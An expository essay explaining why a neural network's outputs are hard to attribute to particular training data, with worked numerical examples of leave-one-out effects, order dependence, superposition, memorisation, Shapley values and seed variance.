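# Why it is hard to trace a neural network's output to the training that caused it

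## Neural networks, training and the question of what caused an output

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It computes the output through layers of simple arithmetic that use many adjustable numbers, called weights. A deep neural network has many layers, and the large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights. Developers set the weights through a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure usually starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time over a very large collection of examples.

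When a network produces a wrong or harmful output, people often want to know what in its training caused it. The cause might be one document, a set of mislabelled scans or a late round of adjustment. The developer needs to know this to repair the model, and a regulator or a court may need it to judge an update or assign fault. The cause is hard to find, even with access to the whole network and all of its training data.

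### How a network gets its weights

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. It is large when the network's output is far from the desired one and small when the two are close. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training consists of applying one rule over and over:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The developer chooses the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of each change. The minus sign means that the weights move in the direction that lowers the loss. One application of the rule is a training step, and in practice each step uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples.

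A model with a single weight, w, shows the arithmetic. Suppose its output is w times the input, the loss is the squared difference between the actual and desired output, w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Example A pairs the input 1 with the desired output 2. The gradient is 2 × 1 × (0 − 2) = −4, so the first step raises w from 0 to 0.4. Example B pairs the input 2 with the desired output 2. With w at 0.4, the model's output for B is 0.8, the gradient is 2 × 2 × (0.8 − 2) = −4.8, and the second step raises w to 0.88. Training a real network applies the same calculation to all of its weights at once, often for hundreds of thousands of steps.

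The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, which lets developers resume an interrupted run or compare the model at different points.

Developers of language models divide training into stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of new data, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, called rollouts. A scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

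Current models go through more stages than these three. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly published language model, describes a base model that went through pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts. The developers then made two variants, Think and Instruct, each with its own supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on pairs of a better and a worse answer) and reinforcement learning. They also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Each later stage changes the weights produced by the one before it, so a fault in the Instruct variant could come from any of at least six stages, or from some combination of them.

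### Two questions about one output

When a network gives a strange answer, one can ask what in the model and its input produced that answer, and also what in the training led the model to answer this way. People easily confuse the two questions because an answer to the first often suggests an answer to the second.

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel 2020) describes how researchers at Google took a network that recognised objects in photographs and generated images that scored highly for each label. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but also the forearms and biceps lifting them. This is evidence that arms raised the finished model's score for "dumbbell". The researchers suggested that the network might never have received a picture of a dumbbell without an arm. That is a plausible claim about the training, but the generated images cannot establish it. Someone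 would have to look through the training photographs, then train the network again with pictures of dumbbells without arms added, to see whether the arms disappeared from the generated images.

Researchers have separate methods for the two questions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of attribution, each of which scores possible sources of a single output. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, such as pixels or words, and component attribution scores parts of the network, such as neurons or layers. Both work on the trained model as it stands. Data attribution scores each training example, so it addresses how training led to the output.

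These scores do not necessarily measure causes. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring inputs, most of these methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference set of inputs. Those associations can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that real data satisfy even more rarely.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the three kinds of attribution use much the same techniques and differ mainly in perspective. This seems right about the mathematics, but in practice they require very different amounts of computation. To test whether a word in the input mattered, a researcher can delete it and run the model again, which takes a moment. To test whether a training example mattered, the researcher has to delete it and retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues identify the computation needed for retraining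 as the main limitation of this test.

### Software version history and training logs

Faults are easier to trace in ordinary software than in a neural network. A program is a list of instructions that people wrote, so when it fails, a programmer can often find the faulty line and see why it is wrong. Programmers also keep a history of every change. If today's version fails a test that the version from 1,024 changes ago passed, they can test the version halfway between, keep the half that begins with a pass and ends with a failure, and repeat. Ten tests are enough to find a change that introduced the failure. That change is typically a few lines long, and its author and date are recorded. Safety rules for aircraft and medical devices also call for documented links between requirements, code and tests.

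In large programs, this method can fail for a long time. Creel cites two standard cosmology software packages that contained errors nobody in the field had noticed until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey compared the packages' results. Climate models accumulate kludges, which are local fixes that make the program run but have no theoretical basis, and these make it hard to tell which part caused an error. Still, once someone has found a mistake in a program, they can correct the line that contains it.

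A developer can run the halving search over a network's checkpoints too, and might find that an unwanted behaviour appeared between step 40,000 and step 41,000. But training made a thousand small changes across all of the weights between those checkpoints, and no line of text corresponds to the behaviour. The changes also depended on the weights that the first 40,000 steps had produced, so the same thousand batches would have changed the weights of a different checkpoint differently. Creel observes that researchers typically repair a network by retraining it with different data, since it is difficult to tell which group of neurons to alter.

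A complete training log would not make up for this, even if it contained the random seed, every batch in order and every change to the weights. For the one-weight model, the log would have two entries, which would correctly record that A raised w by 0.4 and B raised it by 0.48.

If the model is trained again without A, B's step starts from w = 0, where its gradient is −8, and raises w to 0.8. Leaving out A therefore lowers the final weight from 0.88 by only 0.08, a fifth of the amount logged for A, because B's step is larger without A and makes up most of the loss. Leaving out B instead gives a final weight of 0.4, a difference of 0.48. The two differences add up to 0.56 rather than 0.88, so they cannot be treated as each example's share of the final weight.

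Each of these differences is a leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a result when a developer retrains the model without one example. The log covers only the original training run, so it doesn't include the result of training without that example. With one weight and two examples, anyone can work out that result on paper, but for a large network it takes another training run.

### Which kinds of opacity concern training

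Writers on AI often attribute the difficulty to opacity, meaning that people cannot follow how a system gets from input to output even with full access to it. The literature also uses the word in several other senses, not all of which are relevant to training history.

Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, identifies three sources of opacity. Companies keep their systems secret. Most people lack the expertise to read code. Machine learning relies on mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions, which does not match the way people reason, so even experts with full access struggle to understand it. Secrecy directly hinders tracing an output to its training, because an outside investigator who has neither the data nor the logs cannot begin. Lack of expertise matters less here. The mismatch with human reasoning mostly concerns the finished model, though training also involves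 too many steps for people to inspect.

An older definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that matters for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers this definition too narrow even for simulations. Training a large network clearly fits it, since no human could examine every step. The one-weight model does not fit it, because we can see both of its steps, yet finding the effect of A still took a second calculation. Removing opacity in Humphreys's sense would therefore not be enough to trace an output to its training.

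Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person might know about a computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. A system can have any of these without the others. Creel notes in a footnote that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. The learning algorithm can be clear, as the update rule above is, even when the learned one is obscure.

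Training is a run of a program with the training data as its input, so run transparency comes closest to what an investigator of training history needs. Creel's example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If it relies on records of prior arrests, and the police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, its predictions will be skewed too. Nobody could discover this from the algorithm or the code without knowing how the data came about. Even so, full run transparency for a training run amounts to the complete log, and for the one-weight model the complete log was wrong about A's contribution by a factor of five.

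Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, object to calling networks black boxes because people designed and built them, so we know their mechanism. They have a point about the architecture and the update rule, and "black box" is a poor name for something whose every number can be inspected. But knowing the mechanism of training does not give us the leave-one-out effect of an example, just as it did not for A.

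Three separate obstacles make it hard to trace an output to the training that caused it. People may not understand the finished model, they may be unable to reconstruct the effect of its training, or they may not have the records. A company with perfect records can still face the first two obstacles, and progress in reading a network's internal workings would not by itself remove the second or third.

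### Two models that allow tracing

Some kinds of model do connect each answer to the examples behind it, most directly the nearest-neighbour classifier. According to *Nearest Neighbors*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, this method stores the training examples rather than trying to build a general internal model. To label a new case, it finds the most similar examples and takes a majority vote.

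A classifier of this type that uses three neighbours might label a photograph of a mole malignant because two of the three nearest stored photographs show malignant moles and the third shows a benign one. A doctor can look at all three. Deleting any other stored photograph would not change the label. Deleting one of the two malignant neighbours would bring in the fourth-nearest photograph, and the label would flip only if that one were benign. Even here, an example that took part in the vote may have made no difference to the label, but checking only requires looking at the fourth-nearest photograph.

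When the method predicts a number, by averaging the values of the k nearest examples, there is an exact shortcut. *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression* (2024) gives the prediction for a stored example, with that example itself left out, as

(k + 1)/k × (prediction from k + 1 neighbours) − 1/k × (the example's own value)

The formula works because a stored example is always its own nearest neighbour. If k is 3, the example's own value is 10 and its next three neighbours have the values 4, 6 and 8, then the average of all four is 7. The formula gives 4/3 × 7 − 10/3 = 6, which is the average of 4, 6 and 8, without removing the example.

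Linear regression stores no examples, but it has a formula for the effect of each one. Take A and B again, with the same one-weight model. Instead of taking steps, least-squares regression solves directly for the weight with the smallest total loss, which is the sum of input × desired output divided by the sum of the squared inputs: (2 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 1.2. Without A the answer is 4/4 = 1. The effect of A is 0.2, and it is available without refitting, as

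input × error / (sum of squared inputs − input²)

where the error is the desired output minus the model's output. For A this is 1 × 0.8/(5 − 1) = 0.2. With many weights the formula has the same form in matrices: (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where X holds all the inputs, xᵢ and eᵢ are the input and error of one example, and hᵢ, its leverage, measures how unusual that input is. Statisticians have relied on such results since the 1970s. Cook's distance, which dates from 1977, summarises how far a fitted regression moves when one observation drops out, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) treats it as the leave-one-out measure for linear models.

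With the same model and the same data, the effect of A was 0.08 under two training steps and is 0.2 under least squares. An example's effect therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the example. The two-step result depended on the starting value of w and the order of the examples, whereas least squares has one solution here whatever the order.

Neither success depends much on how easily a person can follow the model. "Multiply the input by 0.88" is about as transparent as a model can be, but nothing in the number 0.88 identifies A or B. A nearest-neighbour classifier can measure similarity using features from a deep network. Nobody can then say why two photographs count as close, but every answer can still be traced to particular stored photographs. Researchers have used such classifiers as stand-ins for the network itself. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*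 describes an estimator that extracts features with a pretrained model and calculates leave-one-out effects on a nearest-neighbour classifier built from them. These effects are exact for the classifier but may not match those in the original network.

A deep network's final weights depend on the seed, the order of the batches and every training step. The network doesn't store a list of its training examples, and no general formula gives the final weights directly from the data. The exact way to find out what one example contributed is to leave it out and train again, as with A.

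## How training spreads every example across shared weights

A training step usually changes most or all of a network's weights, and every later step changes the same weights again. By the end of training, each weight is the result of a very large number of small changes from very different examples. If each example had its own weights, nobody would need to retrain the network to find out what an example contributed.

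### Why the updates do not split into contributions

The final weights equal the starting weights plus the sum of all the updates:

final weights = starting weights + update 1 + update 2 + … + last update

The sum is exact, but it doesn't divide the result among the batches, because each update also depends on the weights that all the earlier batches produced. A different third batch would have changed the thousandth update too.

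The update to one weight depends on the current values of the others, and that weight's new value then affects the next update to all of them. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) describe this as feedback and compare it to how predator and prey populations affect each other. They point out that such loops blur the order of cause and effect.

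A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show the consequences. This time the output is w², which is what two layers compute for the input 1 if each multiplies by w. The loss is a quarter of the squared error, so the gradient is (w² − target) × w. The learning rate is 0.1 and w starts at 1, so the output before training is 1. Two new examples, A and B, have the same input but conflicting targets, 3 for A and 0 for B, as might happen when two people label the same photograph.

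If A comes first, its gradient is (1 − 3) × 1 = −2 and w rises to 1.2. The gradient for B is then (1.44 − 0) × 1.2 = 1.728, so w falls to 1.0272. If B comes first, its gradient is (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 and w falls to 0.9. The gradient for A is then (0.81 − 3) × 0.9 = −1.971, and w rises to 1.0971.

| Training | Final weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.81 |
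| A, then B | 1.0272 | 1.055 |
| B, then A | 1.0971 | 1.204 |

Training on A and then B raises the output from 1 to 1.055. Without A the output would have been 0.81, so A raised it by 0.245. Without B it would have been 1.44, so B lowered it by 0.385. These two effects add up to −0.14, but the actual change was +0.055. In the earlier one-weight model, the leave-one-out effects also didn't add up to the actual change, but here their sum has the wrong sign as well.

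The mismatch arises because B's update depends on A. B lowers w by 0.1 if it comes first but by 0.1728 if it comes after A, because A has moved the output further from B's target. The extra 0.0728 exists only because both examples were in the training data, and any rule for dividing it between them is a convention.

The order of the examples also matters. When A comes second, its effect on the output is 1.204 − 0.81 = 0.394, about 60% more than when it comes first. The final weight isn't enough to identify which examples produced it. A single example with the target 1.272 would have moved w from 1 to 1.0272 in one step, the same value that A and B produced together.

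Longer training would remove the order dependence in this small model. If training kept alternating between A and B with smaller and smaller steps, w would settle near 1.22, where the total loss is lowest, whichever example went first. However, −1.22 has the same total loss, and a run that started from w = −1 would end up there. The two weights give the same output here, but a deep network's loss has many low points, and the network can behave differently at each. According to *The Order Is The Message* (2026), the order of the data can determine which low point training reaches. Large language models also often stop training before they settle. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that these models often go through their training data only once.

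### Order effects in real networks

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network on images of handwritten digits in two orders that differed only in the positions of two swapped images. Existing methods for estimating influence gave one of these images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. These methods use formulas instead of retraining the network, so the formulas may account for some of the difference. The calculation above showed the opposite pattern, with A having more effect when it came later, so there is no general rule that early or late examples count for more.

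Wang and colleagues found a more complicated pattern when they estimated the influence of each batch on a language model with 410 million weights. Influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. They explain that, for instance, an early document about quantum computing matters less to the final model if many similar documents follow it.

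The order of the training data can also change what a network relies on. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) compares how two versions of a digit classifier, trained on the same data in different orders, told a 2 from a 7. One version started from the corner at the centre right of the 7. The other started from a dot at the upper centre and mistook more 7s for 2s. Two runs are too few to show how common such differences are.

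Results for large groups of examples seem steadier. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs of Pythia, a family of openly published language models, with different starting weights and data orders. Across ordinary runs, broadly the same subject areas contributed little at the same points in training, although data order may have caused somewhat more variation than the starting weights. One run in which learning failed had a very different pattern. A claim about the influence of scientific text in general may therefore still hold after retraining, even when a claim about one article does not.

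Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity of training may be irreducible, since removing the feedback and the sensitivity to data would change how networks learn. To show how little inspection reveals, they cite an experiment by Koh and Liang (2017) in which an invisible change to one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images. But "irreducible" may be too strong for the narrower task of finding one example's effect. The two-example model has both feedback and order dependence, yet we can still find A's effect by training the model without A.

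### Distributed representation and superposition

With only one weight, A and B had to share it. A large network has billions of weights, but examples about French cookery and examples about tax law still change many of the same ones.

Whether they do depends partly on how the network represents what it has learned. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron computes one number, called an activation. A feature is a pattern of activity corresponding to something recognisable, such as a topic or a style. The simplest arrangement would give every feature its own neuron. In a distributed representation, each feature is instead a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. A layer's activations can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a feature as a direction in that space.

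Suppose a layer has two neurons. One feature raises both activations equally, and another raises the first activation and lowers the second by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, so adding the activations fully recovers the first feature and subtracting them fully recovers the second.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles and some must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated this in small networks trained to pass a list of made-up features through a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list. One network had to pass five features through two dimensions. When most features were present most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the other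 three. When each feature was usually absent, it kept more than two, in overlapping directions. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and with 80 in 20, behaved similarly.

Five directions can fit into two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reports this arrangement in trained toy models. If only feature 1 is present, with the value 1, the activity measures 1 along that feature's direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along each of the other two. The four false readings are called interference. A network can filter them out by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others.

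The filter fails if features 1 and 3 are present together, because both read as zero while feature 2, which is absent, reads as 0.31. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for features that rarely occur together, such as most topics in a large body of text.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. More recently, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition in them. These models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that they read and write, in at most a few thousand dimensions. The overlaps can still be slight. If n directions share m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

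√((n − m) / (m × (n − 1)))

or more, on a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. For 50,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions this comes to 0.015, and directions chosen at random typically overlap by about the same amount.

Tokens are easy to count, but topics, styles and other abstract features are not, so the evidence about those is less direct. Researchers often cite polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as evidence of superposition, but the two neurons described earlier were polysemantic without it. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the directions of the features. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks meant to separate a layer's activity into individual features. The same paper reports that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from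 their random starting points scored almost as well on several tests as fully trained ones, so good scores on those tests are weak evidence that a method has found the network's own features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Why overlap hides an example's trace

If features overlap, the weights that connect them overlap too. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has 100 features in 20 dimensions. It stores 100 × 20 = 2,000 numbers, which determine 100 × 100 = 10,000 effective connections between features. Changing one stored number changes the connections between one feature and all the others. A training example that contains only that feature can therefore alter how the network handles unrelated inputs.

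Some of the resulting connections help the network with its task, and others are by-products of the crowding. When Olah and colleagues trained two copies of the toy model from different random seeds, only the useful connections matched. In a more realistic version, the two kinds overlapped in size, so ignoring the small connections would not separate them. Measuring what each connection contributes would, but this takes too much computation for a large model with very many features. Olah and colleagues describe their note as very preliminary. If they are right, an investigator who finds a connection between two topics in a network cannot tell from its strength whether the network learned it from any training example.

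Even if a tool isolated a feature, such as one for French text, it would probably reflect millions of documents, with nothing to show which of them mattered. The problem already arises with a single weight, so it doesn't depend on the superposition hypothesis.

### Memorised text

Some training examples can be traced. Language models can reproduce certain passages of their training text word for word, and anyone with access to the training data can then look those passages up. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checks whether it continues with the other 50.

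A match alone is not proof, because a capable model can also guess predictable text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. The method worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the model had probably seen many times. It also worked for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

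Cooper and colleagues therefore compared training text with similar text that the model could not have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after that period. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 0.04% on the later ones. That 0.04% came from a single match, which turned out to be in the training data after all. For continuations of only 10 tokens, the figures were 7.54% and 1.84%, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation.

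This test counts only what the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. When Cooper and colleagues instead calculated how probable each 50-token continuation was, the share they could attribute to memorisation rose to 2.64%, at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates of 0.1% to 10% of training sequences and stresses that these are averages for particular models, datasets and procedures.

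Memorisation of individual works can be far from the average. In Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorisation for 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but for practically none of *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data. Much of this text would never appear in practice. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage, and the weakest cases would take around 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

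*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier research that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise repeated text more. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites a finding that text seen later in training is more likely to be memorised.

Memorisation can also be defined by cause. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes counterfactual memorisation as the expected change in a model's loss on an example when that example is in the training data rather than left out. This is the example's leave-one-out effect on its own loss, averaged over training runs. A word-for-word match is much easier to obtain, but it doesn't show which copy of the text was responsible. If a passage from a novel also appears on fan sites and in reviews, removing the novel might not stop the model from reproducing the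 passage.

Even memorised examples may not have weights of their own. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) extended the toy models of superposition to small training sets. According to Anthropic's summary, the networks stored individual data points in superposition when trained on little data, and features when trained on more. If large models memorise in a similar way, a recited passage is spread over shared weights like everything else, and people can trace it because they recognise the words in the output.

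Most of the Wikipedia passages showed no sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues caution that the model may still have encoded some of them in a form the test did not reveal. Every passage also changed the weights during training and may have affected answers that share no wording with it. Comparing outputs with the training data cannot measure those effects.

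## What removing data and retraining can show

Researchers judge estimates of an example's effect that take less computation by comparing them with the effect measured by retraining without the example. But the measured effect can be zero for an example that mattered, and it changes with the random seed. Retraining also takes at least one training run for every example or group of examples.

### The leave-one-out effect

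Let D be the training data, T(D) the weights that training produces from D, and m a measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on one test question. The leave-one-out effect of an example z is

m(T(D)) − m(T(D without z))

A positive effect means the example raised the measurement. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence this way for both single examples and groups of examples.

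Removing an example and retraining measures its effect without any theory of how the network works. If two training runs differ only in one example, that example accounts for any difference in the result. The comparison also matches a repair that a developer could make by deleting bad data and retraining. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes how researchers commonly use retraining to test attribution methods that need less computation. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, then calculate the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the outputs the method predicted and the outputs of the retrained models.

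Removing an example is only one way to change the training data, and other changes can give different results. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated exact effects for a simple classifier of clothing pictures, chosen because it has a single best set of weights. Examples ranked by the effect of removing them came out in a different order when ranked by the effect of giving them extra weight. The ranking also changed when the researchers measured the model's raw score for a label instead of its loss. Because the effects were exact, these differences came from the choice of data change and measurement, not from estimation errors. A claim that one example mattered more than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both.

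### Redundant examples

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight w, which starts at 0, and is trained with a learning rate of 0.5. Two training examples, A and B, are identical, each with an input of 1 and a desired output of 1. Whichever example comes first has a gradient of 2 × 1 × (0 − 1) = −2, which raises w to 1. The other example then has a gradient of zero and leaves w unchanged.

Either A or B alone would have raised w to 1, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Without both, w would have stayed at 0. An investigator who tested the examples one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although everything the model learned came from the two of them.

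Redundancy can also be partial. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 20 copies of the example, w ends at 0.988, and removing one copy lowers it by 0.003. The 20 separate effects add up to about 0.06, a small fraction of the copies' combined effect.

Philosophers of causation call such cases overdetermination. Their usual example is two stones that hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. On a simple counterfactual test, an event is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it, so neither stone caused the window to break. One reply is that the two stones together are the cause. Another is that each stone is a cause, because the break would have depended on it if the other stone had been absent.

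If the model trained on A before B, A made the entire change and B made none. Philosophers call this preemption. When one stone breaks a window and another flies through the empty frame a moment later, most people would say that the first stone broke the window. By the same reasoning, A caused the change in the model and B did not, yet the leave-one-out effect is 0 for both.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, follows the second reply. It considers every order in which someone could add the examples to an empty dataset, retraining after each addition:

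Shapley value of z = average over all orders of [V(examples before z, and z) − V(examples before z)]

Here V(S) is the measurement after training on the set S. If A joins the dataset before B, A adds 1 to V and B adds 0. The reverse is true if B joins first, so each adds one half on average.

In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed this rule for valuing training data, with V as the model's overall performance, because the leave-one-out effect did not meet their conditions for a fair valuation. Wang and Jia (2022) note in *Data Banzhaf* that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four standard conditions. One condition is that the shares add up to the whole, and the leave-one-out effects of A and B do not.

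Shapley values also add up to the actual change in the earlier model with the output w², where the output rose by 0.055 but the leave-one-out effects of two conflicting examples added up to −0.14. A raised the output by 0.44 alone and by 0.245 in the presence of B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3425. B's Shapley value is −0.2875, and the two add up to 0.055. But removing A would lower the output by 0.245, not 0.3425, so the Shapley value does not predict the effect of removing an example.

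Data Shapley does not always divide credit sensibly. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) argues that it rewards copying. If a data seller adds nine copies of someone else's example, each of the ten gets a tenth of the value, and the seller collects nine tenths without adding any information. Dividing credit this way can also hide the source of an error. If a thousand web pages repeat a false claim and any one of them would have taught it to the model, each page gets a thousandth of the credit and none stands out.

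Removing a group of examples is more useful for planning a repair than removing a single one, because it measures the effect of removing all copies of an example at once. But the right group is hard to find. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) points out that finding the most influential group of a given size is a combinatorial problem. A dataset of 50,000 images contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and far more groups of ten. Many methods avoid the search by scoring examples individually and adding up the scores, but this ignores interactions between examples and can count near-duplicates several times.

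In practice, an investigator would start with groups of documents that share something, such as a source, a topic or nearly identical wording. This works for obvious copies but may miss two documents that taught the same behaviour in different words.

### Random seeds

The starting weight and the order of the examples stayed fixed in these small models. Training a real network with a different random seed changes both, and often changes the outputs too.

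Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much the random seed matters for an image classifier. Average accuracy on the test images was 94.42%, but some seeds gave more than 95%. To test whether those networks were better, Jordan divided the test images into two halves and trained 60,000 networks for each of several training lengths. After the longest training, the network with the highest score on the first half did no better than average on the second. The seed seems to have changed which images the network got right, with little effect on its general quality. Anyone trying to explain a single output has to deal with this variation.

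Vary and colleagues compared the variation caused by the random seed with the variation caused by the choice of training subset. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the seed variance was 3.43 times the subset variance. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. One likely reason for the difference is that researchers usually start these language models from pretrained weights, so the seed sets fewer of the starting weights.

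Such noise also makes good predictions look bad. If a method's predictions have the correlation ρ with the true average outputs, and λ is the ratio of the two variances, the correlation measured with R retrained models per subset is

ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

For the image classifier, a perfect method would appear to have a correlation of only 0.48 if one model were trained on each subset, and 0.77 if five were. Vary and colleagues estimated the seed variance and corrected for it, which gave them the usual five-seed score with a half to a fifth as many training runs.

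Even when larger groups are removed, the results can still depend on the random seed used in training. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) reports an experiment that removed whole clusters of images from the training data of image generators. The most important cluster was the same for models trained with different seeds only 25% of the time, compared with 8.33% by chance.

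The effect of a single example is usually much smaller. Suppose that a model's output varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that removing an example shifts the average output by 0.05. If a researcher trains n models with the example and n without it, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.5 × √(2/n)

The shift of 0.05 equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.025, which requires an n of 800, or 800 models trained with the example and 800 without it. Even then, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Detecting the shift in four attempts out of five takes about 1,600 models of each kind.

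Mlodozeniec and colleagues found much the same in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They compared an estimate of each example's effect with the results of retraining. The correlation was close to 0 with single runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. Earlier researchers had taken such low correlations as a failure of the estimates, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". Their result supports this for a small network, where hundreds of runs per example are feasible. For a large model, an effect that takes hundreds of runs to detect may be impossible to check.

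### One model or the average over seeds

Averaging results over random seeds shows what a learning algorithm would do on average with different data, which *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes from what one specific model would have done.

If a method predicts a model's output from its training data alone, its expected squared error has two parts:

(prediction − average output)² + variance of the output across runs

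Ilyas and Engstrom call the first part reducible because a better method would bring the prediction closer to the average. They call the second part irreducible because it comes from the random seed, so no method that attributes outputs to data can remove it.

Suppose the order of the two examples in the w² model is random, so that the output is 1.055 half the time and 1.204 the other half, with an average of 1.129. A method that predicts 1.10 has an expected squared error of 0.0064. Predicting the average exactly would remove the reducible part, 0.0009, but leave the 0.0055 that comes from the random order.

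The two questions also have different answers here. A raises the output by 0.245 if it comes first and by 0.394 if it comes second, so its average effect is about 0.32, which is not its effect in any individual run. A developer deciding whether to use A in the next model needs the average, while someone investigating a model that has already caused harm needs the effect for the order the developer used. Ilyas and Engstrom note that a perfect method for single models would also answer the question about averages, since one could apply it to many seeds and average the results. A method that gives only the average would not answer the question about a single model.

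To measure how removing data affects one particular model, a researcher fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. Repeated runs on the same data then produce the same model, so any difference after a deletion comes from the deletion. Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC to estimate the effects of deletions in this setting.

Even with everything else fixed, the researcher has to decide how to remove the example. If every later example moves forward by one place, all the later batches change, and the measured effect includes the effect of partly reshuffling the data. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by setting the example's weight in the loss to zero and keeping all other examples in their original batches.

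Fixing the random seed removes the noise, but training remains sensitive to small changes. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, as Ilyas and Engstrom point out, so a slight change in an example's weight can change the result erratically. Deleting an example might then alter an answer much as deleting almost any other example would have. The effect on that particular model is real, but it is poor evidence that the example's content had anything to do with the answer.

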